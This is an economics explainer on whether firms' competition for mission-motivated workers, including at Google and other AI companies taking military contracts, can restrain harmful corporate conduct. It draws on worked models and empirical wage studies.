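# Can competition for mission-motivated workers restrain harmful corporate conduct?

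## How could competition for workers restrain a company?

Companies compete for workers, and many workers care what their employer does as well as what it pays. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage, and at least a dozen resigned; management then told staff it would let the contract lapse, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). In 2026, hundreds of employees signed a letter against a new deal that lets the US military use Google's Gemini models on classified networks, but management kept the deal, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

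An economic argument lies behind both episodes. Some business is profitable because part of its cost falls on people outside the firm. A factory that dumps waste in a river avoids the cost of treating it, and the people downstream cannot charge it for the damage. But if the workers it needs dislike the dumping, they ask for higher pay, turn the job down, complain or quit, so the harm costs the owners money too. When that cost is larger than the profit from the harm, even owners who care only about money do better to stop. Restraint here means a firm's choice to give up otherwise profitable business because it harms outsiders.

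Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* defines a mission as the attributes of a project that lead some people to value its success over and above the money they earn from it. Motivated workers, whom the paper calls "motivated agents", get that extra benefit when they work for an employer whose mission they share. The definition doesn't require the mission to benefit anyone else. The paper's examples include doctors who want to save lives and soldiers who want to defend their country, but an engineer who believes in a weapons programme is also a motivated worker under this definition. Competition for motivated workers can therefore restrain, at most, the harms those workers object to.

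### Six conditions

For the argument to work in a particular firm, six things have to hold.

1. Workers mind the harm. Enough people in the jobs that matter must think the conduct wrong, and think so strongly enough to give something up over it.
2. They can see it. Google had sought to conceal the Maven contract by working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, The Intercept (2018) reported. Secrecy goes further in classified work. The employees who signed the 2026 letter wrote that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge", according to Quartz (2026).
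3. They have a comparable job to go to. Economists call a worker's best alternative the outside option. Here it has to come close on pay and also lack the feature that the worker objects to. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's in 2026, Nolan reported, which left an objector few big AI employers to move to.
4. They are hard to replace. If an equally good recruit is waiting at the same wage, a resignation costs the firm a few weeks of interviews.
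5. The cost of losing them exceeds the profit from the harm. Google executives played Maven down as a $9 million contract while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, as The Intercept revealed. Those are revenues, not profits, but a firm can absorb many more resignations for the larger sum than for the smaller.
6. Managers notice and respond. Recruits who never apply leave no trace in the personnel files, and the executive who wins a contract may not be the one who has to fill the vacancies.

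If any one of these conditions fails completely, competition for workers won't restrain the company. Otherwise, each is a matter of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If only five people in a firm of a thousand object to a product, but nobody else can do what they do, the firm has a serious problem. Those five have leverage, which is the damage workers can credibly do to a firm by leaving, refusing work or deterring recruits.

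A company may also notice that its conduct makes hiring harder and still not change it. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) mentions in passing that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International both told regulators and shareholders in 2015 that their image made recruitment difficult. Managers there had therefore seen the problem and thought it serious enough to disclose. The companies kept selling cigarettes, presumably because the profit was worth far more than the trouble of hiring.

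Later sections test the six conditions, first on workers in general and then on defence contracts and AI companies.

### What a disliked job costs the employer

A compensating wage differential is the extra pay a job must offer because workers dislike something about it, or the pay workers forgo because they like something about it. Adam Smith described the idea in 1776. He thought that actors and opera singers earned their "exorbitant rewards" partly because the public looked down on their professions, and predicted that if opinion softened, more people would apply and the pay would drop. Sherwin Rosen gave the standard modern account in *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987), in which wages settle where the pay and other advantages of different jobs balance out. Robert Frank applied the idea to moral concerns in "What Price the Moral High Ground?" (1996), which examined what people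 earn, and what they demand, in work that others consider socially irresponsible.

Suppose two software engineering jobs have the same hours, tasks and location. One is at a company that makes accounting software and pays $150,000 a year. The other is at a lender whose most profitable product keeps poor borrowers in debt. Of the 120 suitable engineers in town, 60 do not mind the loans, 30 would work for the lender for an extra $10,000 a year, and 30 would want an extra $40,000. The lender cannot tell which engineers are in which group, so it pays everyone the same.

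| Engineers the lender needs | Wage it has to offer | Extra cost per year, compared with paying $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $150,000 | $0 |
| 90 | $160,000 | $900,000 |
| 100 | $190,000 | $4,000,000 |

To go from 90 engineers to 100, the lender has to hire ten people who want the extra $40,000. The last person a firm must attract to fill its posts is the marginal worker, and that person's demand sets the wage for everybody, including the 60 who would have come for $150,000. Hiring the last ten therefore raises the total wage bill from $14.4 million to $19 million, an increase of $460,000 for each additional engineer.

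Suppose the lender could save $4 million a year by dropping the bad product and hiring all 100 workers at $150,000. If the product earns $3 million, an owner who cared only about profit would drop it. If it earns $50 million, the same owner would pay the extra $4 million in wages and keep the product. The pressure comes entirely from the pay people ask for before they sign, not from protests or resignations.

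Schneider and colleagues write the worker's side of this as a simple rule. A person takes the job if

*w* − *c* − *θm* ≥ *u*,

where *w* is the wage, *c* the effort the job takes (in money terms), *m* how immoral the job seems, *θ* how much this person minds immoral work, and *u* the value of the outside option. A rise in *m* shrinks the supply of willing workers and pushes the wage up, and the push is negligible if workers care little. What counts is the *θ* of the marginal worker. The average can be quite high and the firm will pay nothing extra, so long as it can fill its posts from the people whose *θ* is near zero.

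Wage data do not show these differentials clearly. More capable workers typically have both better pay and better working conditions. Healthcare Economist's *Do more capable workers get better working conditions?* (2012) discusses this puzzle in a review of Rosen's chapter. One likely reason is that people with scarce skills can command more total compensation and take part of it as more pleasant work. A respectable firm may therefore pay more than a disreputable one because it hires more capable people. Measuring how much extra pay workers demand to work for a disreputable firm requires comparing equally able workers in similar jobs, which is hard to do with ordinary pay records.

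### Exit and voice

Workers can put pressure on a company more openly than through wage demands, either by leaving or by staying and pressing for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. Exit includes resigning, and it is reasonable to count never joining as well. Facebook, for instance, reportedly struggled to attract top recruits after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data, though Schneider and colleagues class this as anecdotal evidence.

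When workers quit (exit), the company is hurt, but managers may not learn why and may put the departure down to pay or a long commute. When workers complain (voice), managers learn exactly what the complaint is but can ignore it with little consequence. Exit and voice work best together. Suppose that replacing an engineer costs $200,000 in recruiting fees and lost time, and that 50 engineers sign a petition. If all 50 will stay whatever happens, refusing the petition adds no replacement costs. If each has a one-in-five chance of leaving when managers refuse, the expected cost of refusing the same petition is 50 × 0.2 × $200,000, or $2 million.

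For the threat to be credible, managers must therefore believe that the signers would really leave, which they will judge partly by how good the signers' outside options are. If managers firmly believe it, few people need to leave. The Google employees who wrote to the chief executive in 2018 linked their protest to the risk of losing workers, including potential recruits. They argued that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2018).

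Hirschman also saw that exit can undercut voice. When employees can easily leave, their complaints carry more weight, but fewer of them bother to complain. If those who care most leave first, the remaining staff are less likely to object. In Hirschman's account, loyalty counters this by keeping people at the firm long enough to argue.

Mission-motivated workers' attachment to the mission leads them to object when the company betrays it, but also gives them a reason to stay. Someone who joined a laboratory to cure a disease may threaten to quit over its marketing practices, but quitting would mean giving up their work on the cure. Managers who understand this can discount the threat, so the most devoted staff do not always have the most leverage.

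### Changed conduct or rearranged workers

Workers' objections can change what a firm does, or they can change only who works there while the harm continues. People often mistake evidence of a change in staff for evidence of a change in conduct.

If the lender needs only 60 engineers, it can hire 60 who do not mind the loans. Those who do mind work at the accounting firm or a similar employer for the same $150,000. Half the engineers in town object to the loans, but their objection changes neither the loans nor the lender's wage bill. Economists use the term sorting for this process, in which workers with different values end up at different employers. Sorting is a normal result of a labour market in which tastes differ, and Rosen (1996) gave it particular emphasis in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*. Every engineer may be satisfied with the arrangement, but the borrowers are no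 better off.

If the lender needs 100 engineers, it pays the $40,000 differential, and an economist who studies the town will find that disreputable work commands a premium. The premium is good evidence that workers mind doing such work, but it is also evidence that the lender chose to pay them more rather than stop. A wage premium at a harmful firm is therefore a sign that competition for workers has not restrained the firm, or has restrained it only in part.

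Competition for workers can partially restrain a company. If ten more engineers would bring in less than the $4.6 million they cost, the lender stops hiring at 90 and makes fewer bad loans than it would in a town where nobody cared. This changes its conduct less than closing the product would, and the change is hard to detect because firms don't report the loans they decide not to make.

Some experimental evidence suggests that morally motivated people will avoid harmful jobs even when refusing them does not reduce the harm. Schneider and colleagues set up laboratory labour markets in which some jobs required a dishonest statement and an action that cut donations to good causes. Participants stated the lowest wage they would accept. Wages stayed higher for these jobs than for near-identical harmless ones, and the people who got them tended to be those who had earlier shown less aversion to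 acting immorally. In the second of the two experiments, the number of jobs was fixed, so if one person refused a job, someone else would fill it and the total harm would not fall. Those who took the job could give up some money to lessen the damage. Morally motivated participants still held back, although anyone who cared only about results had every reason to apply.

The researchers conclude that these people wanted to avoid involvement, beyond any wish to prevent harm. If the same is true in offices, a manager can easily accommodate an objector by transferring them to another team in the same firm. The objector would no longer be involved, but the project would continue.

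The same experiment gives only mixed support for the idea that sorting makes matters worse by leaving the harmful work to people with fewer scruples. Participants in the harmful job chose to reduce the damage more often than participants in a matching beneficial job chose to increase the benefit. The researchers had not expected this and offer only tentative explanations, so it would be unwise to rely on it, but it does count against assuming that a firm's conduct must get worse as its critics leave.

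Restraint at one company reduces harm only to the extent that competitors cannot or will not take over the business. In 2026, as Nolan recounts, the AI company Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes" terms, and OpenAI and xAI then signed deals on such terms. Whatever its managers' reasons, Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI models out of the disputed uses.

So resignations, signatures and wage premiums mostly measure how much workers object to a company's conduct. Showing that competition for workers restrained a company requires a case in which it gave up business it would otherwise have kept, and some reason to think it did so because it feared losing staff. Pressure from customers or regulators, or the managers' own consciences, can lead to the same decision.

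## What does the theory of motivated workers predict?

In the example of the lender, workers who disliked the loans either demanded higher pay or went elsewhere, and those who took the job did it as well as anyone. Real employees who lose faith in an employer can also stay, say nothing and put in less effort. Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model of this behavior gives a simple rule for when an employer gains by giving up a mission its workers care about.

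### Effort, bonuses and the mission

An employer hires one worker for one project, which either succeeds or fails. The chance of success equals the worker's effort, *e*, a number between 0 and 1. Effort reduces the worker's well-being by *e*²/2, so each extra bit of effort reduces it more than the last. Success is worth *π* to the employer and *θ* to the worker, on top of any pay, because the worker believes in the mission. Failure is worth nothing to either. This *θ* differs from the one in Schneider and colleagues' rule, which stood for a dislike of immoral work.

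The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. It therefore pays a fixed wage, *w*, plus a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. The worker has no savings, so the employer can't demand money back after a failure, and *w* can't fall below what the worker needs to live on.

The worker expects to gain

*e*(*b* + *θ*) + *w* − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate *b* + *θ* and raises the cost at the rate *e*. The worker stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, so *e* = *b* + *θ*. The mission therefore raises effort as much as a bonus of *θ* would, without the employer having to pay it.

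The employer keeps *π* − *b* from each success, so its expected payoff is

(*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*) − *w*.

A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer a smaller share of the gain. The employer's best choice of bonus is *b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2. Effort is then (*π* + *θ*)/2, and the employer's payoff is (*π* + *θ*)²/4 − *w*. These formulas hold when *π* is larger than *θ* and the worker's outside option is too poor to affect the offer.

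Suppose *π* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.01. One worker shares the employer's mission and has a *θ* of 0.3. Another would prefer a different mission and has a *θ* of 0.1.

| | Matched worker (*θ* = 0.3) | Mismatched worker (*θ* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Effort (chance of success) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Expected pay, wage plus bonus | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Employer's payoff | 0.15 | 0.08 |

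The matched worker succeeds more often and costs less. Mission-driven organisations that pay bigger bonuses should therefore get less effort, because a big bonus is a sign of a poor match. Besley and Ghatak cite studies finding that American for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit ones did. This fits the model but supports it only weakly, since bonuses also make less sense wherever good care is hard to measure.

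### The price of dropping a mission

The employer's payoff depends on the sum *π* + *θ*, so a change in conduct benefits the employer only if it increases that sum. Besley and Ghatak use this rule to explain why public bureaucracies resist reforms that look financially beneficial. The rule also applies to harmful corporate conduct, though they do not discuss it.

Suppose the matched worker's employer is considering a lucrative contract that the worker finds repugnant and that would cut *θ* from 0.3 to 0.1. The employer gains only if the contract raises *π* by more than 0.2, from 0.5 to above 0.7. If *π* rises to 0.65, the employer's payoff falls from 0.15 to 0.13, and if *π* rises to 0.75, the payoff rises to 0.17. An employer whose worker did not care about the mission would accept any increase in *π*. The worker's attachment to the mission therefore rules out every harmful opportunity that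 would reduce *θ* this much and add less than 40% to the value of success, even if nobody resigns or signs anything.

A better outside option does not change this threshold. Suppose the worker could get *u* elsewhere, and *u* is high enough that the employer has to match it. A worker who chooses effort *e* ends up with *e*²/2 + *w*, so matching *u* requires an effort of √(2(*u* − *w*)). The bonus has to supply whatever part of that the mission does not: *b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − *θ*. The employer's payoff becomes

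√(2(*u* − *w*)) × [*π* + *θ* − √(2(*u* − *w*))] − *w*,

and *π* and *θ* again appear only as a sum. The contract still has to add more than 0.2.

The worker's outside option does change how much the employer stands to lose. Let *u* be 0.135, which fixes effort at 0.5. The matched worker gets a bonus of 0.2 and the employer keeps 0.14. If *θ* falls to 0.1 with no gain in *π*, the bonus has to rise to 0.4 and the employer keeps 0.04. The employer loses 0.10 because it pays the whole compensating wage differential. With the poor outside option it lost only 0.07, because the worker had nowhere better to go and bore part of the loss. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, observes that when workers have good alternatives, the employer "taxes away" their enjoyment of the mission by trimming the bonus, so they end up no better off than they would be elsewhere.

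The rule fails for very devoted workers. If *θ* is larger than *π*, the employer pays no bonus and its payoff is *θπ* − *w*, which depends on the product of *θ* and *π* instead of their sum. Suppose *θ* is 0.6 and *π* is 0.3, and a change in conduct lowers *θ* to 0.48 and raises *π* to 0.4. The worker's benefit from success falls by more than the employer's rises, but the product increases from 0.18 to 0.192, so the employer makes the change. Someone this devoted still works hard without a bonus after the employer partly betrays the mission, which gives the employer less reason to avoid doing so.

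Motivation matters most where success is hard to verify. In a variant that Ghatak describes, the employer sees only a signal of the outcome that is correct with probability *q*. Effort is then *b*(2*q* − 1) + *θ*. If *q* is 0.6, each unit of bonus raises effort by only 0.2, so offsetting a fall of 0.2 in *θ* would take an extra bonus of 1.0, twice what success is worth to the employer in the example. At *q* = 0.5 the signal is pure noise and *θ* is the only incentive left. The theory therefore implies that workers have the most leverage when managers can't easily judge their work, as with researchers and carers.

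All of these formulas treat money and mission as interchangeable. Ghatak cites a counterexample from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which fining parents who collected their children late from day care led to more lateness. If extra pay can weaken commitment in the same way, an employer who replaces the mission with cash gets less for the money than the formulas imply, and the formulas understate the mission's value to the employer.

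### Competition between employers

Besley and Ghatak next let employers compete for workers. Some employers care only about profit, others have one of two missions (a religious and a secular school, say), and there are workers to suit each type. An arrangement is stable if no employer and worker could both do better by leaving their current partners for each other. Only arrangements that match every employer with a worker of its own type are stable. In the numbers above, a secular school gets 0.08 with a mismatched teacher and would get 0.15 with a matched one, so it can afford to outbid any employer who values the matched teacher less.

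The proof assumes that employers and workers can see each other's types, that searching is free, and that each mission has as many employers as workers. Real labour markets are far from meeting these assumptions. Even if they did, matching would only conditionally support the idea that workers restrain firms. A firm whose staff object to harm has a lot of *θ* to lose by doing it, but a firm whose staff are comfortable with harmful business loses nothing. A firm that changes its mission can also recover over time by replacing its staff.

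What mission employers must pay also depends on pay in profit-seeking firms, because motivated workers could work there instead. When those firms are short of workers, they bid against each other until the workers receive all the gains. Mission employers then have to match what those firms offer, less the value workers place on the mission. The table keeps the matched worker's *θ* at 0.3, the mission employer's *π* at 0.5 and the fixed wage at 0.01.

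| Value of success to profit-seeking firms | Their bonus | Mission employer's bonus | Mission employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

In the top row, the ordinary firms earn too little to affect the mission employer. In the other two rows, its bonus is 0.3 below theirs. A rich profit-seeking sector therefore leaves mission employers with less, but it also makes them depend more on their workers' goodwill. If the employer in the bottom row let *θ* fall to 0.1 and gained nothing in return, it could not fill the job without losing money.

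None of this happens when profit-seeking firms have more applicants than jobs, because a motivated worker's only alternative is then unemployment. Besley and Ghatak use this to interpret recent British history. In their account, Margaret Thatcher's changes to public services in the 1980s lowered motivation, but because unemployment was high, public employers did not have to respond with better incentives. When private pay rose in the 1990s, public employers began to copy private-sector incentive schemes. This fits the model, but many other things changed in Britain over those years.

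### The compromise mission

So far each employer's mission has been fixed, but in the part of the paper most relevant to restraint, the employer chooses it. Besley and Ghatak describe the mission as a point *x* on a line from 0 to 1. In their example, the line represents a school's curriculum, from secular to religious. It could equally run from refusing all harmful business (0) to accepting any profitable business (1).

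The employer and the worker each have an ideal mission, and each one's benefit from success falls by half the square of the distance between that ideal and the actual mission, *x*. If the contract can specify the mission, the employer picks the *x* that maximizes the sum of the two benefits, *π* + *θ*, which is the midpoint between the two ideals.

Suppose the employer's ideal is 0.8 and the worker's is 0.2. Success at their own ideals is worth 0.5 to the employer and 0.3 to the worker. If the employer insists on 0.8, the worker's benefit from success falls to 0.12 and the employer's payoff is 0.086. If the employer agrees to 0.5, success is worth 0.455 to the employer and 0.255 to the worker, and the employer's payoff rises to 0.116. The compromise lowers the employer's benefit per success by 0.045 and raises the worker's by 0.135. Even a selfish employer therefore wants to compromise, because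 a small departure from its own ideal reduces its benefit only slightly, while a worker who starts far from their ideal gains a lot from each step towards it.

The best compromise is the exact midpoint only if both sides lose equally from moving the same distance away from their ideals. If the employer loses three times as much as the worker, the best compromise lies only a quarter of the way from the employer's ideal to the worker's. This restraint is partial, and it shrinks as the harmful business becomes more profitable.

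The restraint also depends on the employer being able to commit to a mission. Suppose the contract can't specify the mission, and the employer chooses it after hiring. Once the worker has put in the effort for a mission of 0.5, the employer can raise its payoff from 0.116 to 0.132 by switching to 0.8. A worker who expects this will put in only as much effort as they would for a mission of 0.8, which leaves the employer with 0.086. Both sides would have preferred the compromise of 0.5.

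In this theory, a nonprofit charter is useful only because contracts often can't bind an organisation to its mission. A charter that stops owners from pocketing profits removes much of the temptation to depart from it. Besley and Ghatak also see a role for a board of trustees that guards the mission and for leaders who believe in it. More than twenty years later, Ghatak's lecture lists the credibility of an organisation's commitment to its mission among the open questions.

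Legal form may not be enough. Ghatak cites Duggan (2000), who found that nonprofit hospitals in California shifted towards more profitable patients after a reform of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In *Thanks for Nothing*, Ghatak and Mueller argue that nonprofits may exist because motivated workers are in excess supply, which makes the nonprofit form attractive to managers. If firms had to compete for such workers, for-profit firms would drive the nonprofits out. On that view, nonprofit status is hardest to sustain where motivated workers are scarce, which is also where those workers have the most leverage.

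A firm may keep to a mission without a legal commitment if its staff make the mission profitable. Ghatak summarises a 2025 model by Besley, Ghatak and Xu in which every recruit arrives selfish and some take on the values of motivated colleagues. If the starting share of motivated workers is above a certain threshold, a profit-maximising firm should adopt the mission and keep it permanently, because it can spend less on financial incentives. Below that threshold, adopting the mission isn't profitable. The gains build up slowly, so an impatient owner may abandon a mission that would have been profitable in the long run.

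### Restraint as a way of recruiting

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a good match raises effort because the worker likes the employer's mission. Responsible conduct may also help an employer find people who would work hard anyway. Brekke and Nyborg, in *Attracting responsible employees* (2008), model a labour market with responsible "green" firms and "brown" firms that save money by polluting. Managers cannot observe effort, and everyone in a firm earns the same wage, so selfish workers have no financial reason to work hard. Workers with strong moral motives shirk less and prefer a green employer.

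Green firms can therefore pay less. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, explains that the low wage also helps these firms select workers, since people who care only about their own earnings go elsewhere. The firms don't need to test applicants for conscientiousness, because the wage and the firms' conduct sort them.

Suppose a brown firm pays each worker $100,000, and each produces $100,000 of output. A green firm pays $95,000 and spends another $8,000 per worker on cleaner production, for a total of $103,000. If its more conscientious staff produce $105,000 each, the green firm makes money. If they produce only $101,000, it loses money, and the brown firm survives.

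Brekke and Nyborg find that when unobservable effort matters enough to productivity, green firms can drive every brown firm out of business, even if many workers have no moral motivation. This is the most optimistic result in the theory, partly because the restraint reduces a real harm to outsiders. But it assumes that people who care about pollution also work harder, and that managers can't tell who is working. A firm that can measure output well can pay for output, so it has much less need to select workers for their moral motivation.

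In *Workers' Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors*, Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer (2025) model two firms that choose whether to adopt a mission before they compete for workers and customers. Their main example is the nursing home. A mission adds a fixed amount to the cost of each unit of service, but motivated workers get more satisfaction at a firm that has one, and they provide better care. The firms seek only profit and adopt the mission only if it strengthens their position.

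When two firms compete for motivated workers, both, one, or neither may adopt a mission. Missions tend to spread when they cost little and workers value them highly. Two competing mission firms earn the same profit as two ordinary firms would, because customers pay the added cost and workers accept lower wages. Under some conditions, two mission firms and two ordinary firms are both possible equilibria. Under those conditions, if both firms start without a mission, neither gains by adopting one alone, so the industry can stay that way even though both could adopt one together without losing profit. Pressure from workers may therefore be too weak to make one firm adopt restraint alone, but strong enough to sustain it once the whole industry has adopted it.

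### Firms productive enough to hire everyone

The value workers place on a mission is limited, so a sufficiently productive rival can outbid a mission firm for motivated workers. *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2015) derives how productive the rival must be. In the model, a mission firm and an ordinary firm, both profit-seeking, compete for workers who differ in ability and motivation, neither of which the firms can observe. A unit of effort produces 1 unit of output at the mission firm and *k* units at the ordinary firm, and motivated workers get an extra benefit *γ* from each unit of effort at the mission firm.

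If *k* is below 1, the mission firm hires everyone. If *k* is between 1 and 1 + *γ*, motivated workers go to the mission firm and the rest go to the ordinary firm. If *k* is above 1 + *γ*, the ordinary firm hires everyone. With a *γ* of 0.3, for example, the ordinary firm needs a productivity advantage of more than 30% to attract the motivated workers.

The dominant firm still earns less because some workers care about the mission. When *γ* is 0.3, the mission firm could offer an able, motivated worker a total benefit of up to 0.845, counting the satisfaction of the work, but an able worker without motivation no more than 0.5. The dominant firm can't tell the two apart, so it has to give both at least 0.845. At *k* = 1.4 an able worker generates 0.98 there, which leaves the firm at most 0.135. If nobody cared about the mission, it could keep up to 0.48. Like the lender that raised everyone's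 pay to fill its last ten posts, the firm makes less profit but continues the same business.

The same model gives some support to the idea that competition for workers can restrain firms when neither has much of an advantage. Barigozzi and Burani suggest that a firm in tough competition with a near-identical rival might switch to a costlier "green" technology to stand out to environmentally minded workers. The switch is profitable if the gains from those workers' extra effort and lower pay exceed the cost of the technology and of designing contracts for a more varied workforce.

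Workers' ability also affects which employer they choose. *Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2019) models a nonprofit competing with a for-profit firm. Motivated workers get a fixed benefit from being at the nonprofit, regardless of how much they produce. The benefit is the same for able and less able workers, but able workers gain more from joining a firm that earns more from each unit of their effort. Suppose employers can observe ability, and effort costs less able workers 1.4 times as much as it costs able ones. If both firms earn the same from a unit of effort, the for-profit attracts a third of each group. If the for-profit earns 1.5 times as much, it attracts 54% of the able workers and 48% of the others. Once it earns about 2.24 times as much, it attracts all the able workers and about 81% of the others. Barigozzi and Burani also find that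 competition for the most talented workers raises salaries at both firms. The nonprofit always keeps the most motivated of the workers it can hire, but it can lose all the able ones if the for-profit earns enough from their effort.

### Harm to outsiders and collective action

The employer in Besley and Ghatak's model compares *π* with *θ*, and neither includes the losses of people downstream of the factory. Suppose a contract raises *π* by 0.25, lowers *θ* by 0.2 and does damage worth 5 to those people. The employer takes it, and would still take it if the damage were 50, as long as the worker felt no worse about it. Barigozzi and colleagues count a mission's benefit to outsiders when they work out which outcome is best for society, but the firms in their model ignore that benefit when they choose.

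A mission need not be good for outsiders, so motivated workers can also make it more expensive for a firm to stop harmful conduct. If the engineers at an arms maker believe in their weapons, an owner who stops selling to a brutal government lowers their *θ* as well as the firm's revenue, and bears the cost of both.

The models also leave out the extra leverage workers gain by acting together. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the employer has a single worker, who cannot petition, strike or persuade a colleague. Suppose a product needs twenty engineers. If each loses motivation and cuts effort by a quarter, the product ships late, but if they agree to refuse the work, it doesn't ship at all and management knows why.

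They also assume that the disputed project is the worker's own. In a company of thousands, a harmful contract is usually somebody else's project, and an engineer elsewhere in the company may find their own work as satisfying as before. Their *θ* barely changes, so the managers who signed the contract feel little of the pressure that the theory describes. An engineer in that position who wants to stop the contract has to organise with other workers.

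## How much pay do workers in general give up for a responsible employer?

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a firm's loss from betraying its mission depends on how much its workers valued that mission. Economists have tried to measure this value by the pay people give up. In Sweden, men in the industries that people regard as greenest earn about 8% less than similar men elsewhere. In an experiment in Brazil, a sign of responsible conduct raised a job's appeal as much as a 10% pay rise would. Both figures mostly reflect the appeal of good employers. There is far less evidence on how much extra a harmful employer has to pay, and the most direct estimate is under 2%.

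### Pay in Sweden's greenest industries

In *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2020, revised July 2026), Krueger, Metzger and Wu used records covering the entire Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. To find out which industries people think of as green, they asked 300 people recruited through the website Prolific to each rate 30 industries, from a list of 95, on a scale from 1 (unsustainable) to 5 (sustainable). Wellness services, social work and education got the highest ratings. Oil and gas extraction, rubber and plastics, and coal mining got the lowest.

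The researchers then compared pay in the top fifth of industries with pay in all the others. They compared men in the same detailed occupation, year and municipality, with similar schooling and experience, so an accountant at a private school was compared with an accountant at a car maker. They focused on men because military enlistment tests had scored men's reasoning and personality, which gave an unusually good measure of ability. The results for women, using school grades in place of the test scores, were consistent with those for men.

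| Comparison | How much lower pay is in the greener job |
|---|---|
| All men, greenest fifth of industries against the rest | 8.4% |
| Only occupations spread across many industries | 12.7% |
| Only men who never moved between the two groups of industries | 9.7% |
| The same man before and after moving between the groups | 5.1% |
| The same man in the years around a mass layoff at his firm | 5.0% |
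| The top-rated firm in an industry against the industry's other firms | 4.1% |

Green industries don't seem to pay less because they hire less capable people, since 38% of the men in them had a university degree, against 12% elsewhere, and they also scored higher on both enlistment tests. Following the same man from job to job is a stricter check, because whatever is fixed about him stays the same, and it reduces the gap from 8.4% to 5.1%. The gap seems to shrink because men who move give up less pay than others, perhaps because those with the strongest views find a green employer and stay. When Krueger and colleagues made the ordinary comparison using only the men who had moved, they got 5.0%, so hidden differences in ability had not inflated the larger figure. The same check is impossible for men who never moved, so the 9.7% is less secure.

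These are market prices, so they reflect the marginal worker, not the average one. About a third of the working years in the data were in the greenest industries. If jobs were otherwise alike and a taste for green employers explained the whole gap, roughly a third of the men would value such an employer at 8% of pay or more. The rest would value it at less, and many of them might not care at all.

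The raters were an unusual sample, with a median age of 24 and mostly from outside Sweden, and they answered in 2021, four years after the pay data end. But Swiss business students ranked the industries in nearly the same order, and using greenhouse gas emissions per employee instead of the survey gives a pay gap of about 6% rather than 8%. People's impressions seem to matter more than emissions, since pay was not clearly lower in industries, such as rubber and plastics, that rank as clean on emissions but not in the survey. That fits the condition that workers have to see a harm before they can demand higher pay because of it.

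### Conscience, pleasant work or shared profits

Workers may accept lower pay in green industries simply because the jobs are nicer in other ways. Krueger and colleagues therefore had people rate the same industries on work-life balance, career prospects, job security, physical demands, governance and social responsibility. Controlling for these ratings left a pay gap of 10.9%, slightly larger than before. When they instead controlled for official records, including dismissals, sick days, hospital stays and parental leave, the gap was 6.4%.

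In a separate labour force survey, full-time workers in the greenest industries were less likely than others to work under 40 hours a week, so shorter weeks do not explain the lower pay. The pay gap also persists as workers get older, at between 7% and 10% at every age examined from 30 to 55. It does shrink for people who stay with one employer, from about 10% in the first years to about 4% after ten. Some of the early gap may therefore be pay that workers give up in exchange for steadier raises later, although people who stay at a firm for ten years are not typical of those who join it.

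No list of controls can cover everything that makes a job pleasant. Social work, education and health care are all near the top of the green ranking, and an accountant may accept lower pay at a private school because he likes schools, not because he cares about carbon emissions. That would still count as a mission in the sense used here, but his attachment is to the line of business, and the school's owners could cut corners in many ways without losing it.

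Profit sharing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Firms in lucrative industries often share some of their profits with staff, so an oil company might pay its accountants well even if nobody minded working there. Krueger and colleagues reply that if greener conduct makes firms more profitable, profit sharing would raise pay in green firms, the opposite of what they find. That is a fair reply where green firms are the profitable ones, but it doesn't address the possibility that dirty firms pay more because they have larger profits to share.

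Comparing firms within an industry avoids much of this problem, since competitors are more alike. The researchers used environmental ratings from MSCI, a company that scores firms for investors. The top-rated firm in each industry paid 4.1% less than the others, but the margin of error just includes zero, and the gap fell to 1.6% when the researchers followed the same workers. Across the full rating scale, there was no clear relationship between a firm's rating and its pay, though pay fell slightly at firms whose ratings improved.

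So the part of the pay gap that depends on a firm's own behavior could well be 2% to 4%, with the rest due to its industry. The firm's part could also be larger, because few job applicants look up a firm's MSCI score.

### Pay in a year of bad news

The finding closest to a penalty for misconduct comes from the same Swedish paper. RepRisk, a data company, scans thousands of news outlets, campaign groups and official sources for bad news about firms' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. It gives each firm a score from 0 to 100, which rises most when the news is new, serious and widely reported, and falls back to zero over two years if no more bad news follows.

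Krueger and colleagues matched these scores to Swedish pay for 2008 to 2015. In years when a firm's score rose, its workers earned about 1.5% more than the same firm's workers did in other years. When the researchers followed individual workers instead of firms, the figure was 1.9%. Booming business might lead a firm both to pollute more and to pay more, so the researchers also adjusted for how much value the firm produced from its assets, and the estimates barely changed.

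Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who earn an average of $60,000. Raising their pay by 1.5% costs the firm $900,000 a year, which can change a close decision but won't stop harmful conduct that is very profitable.

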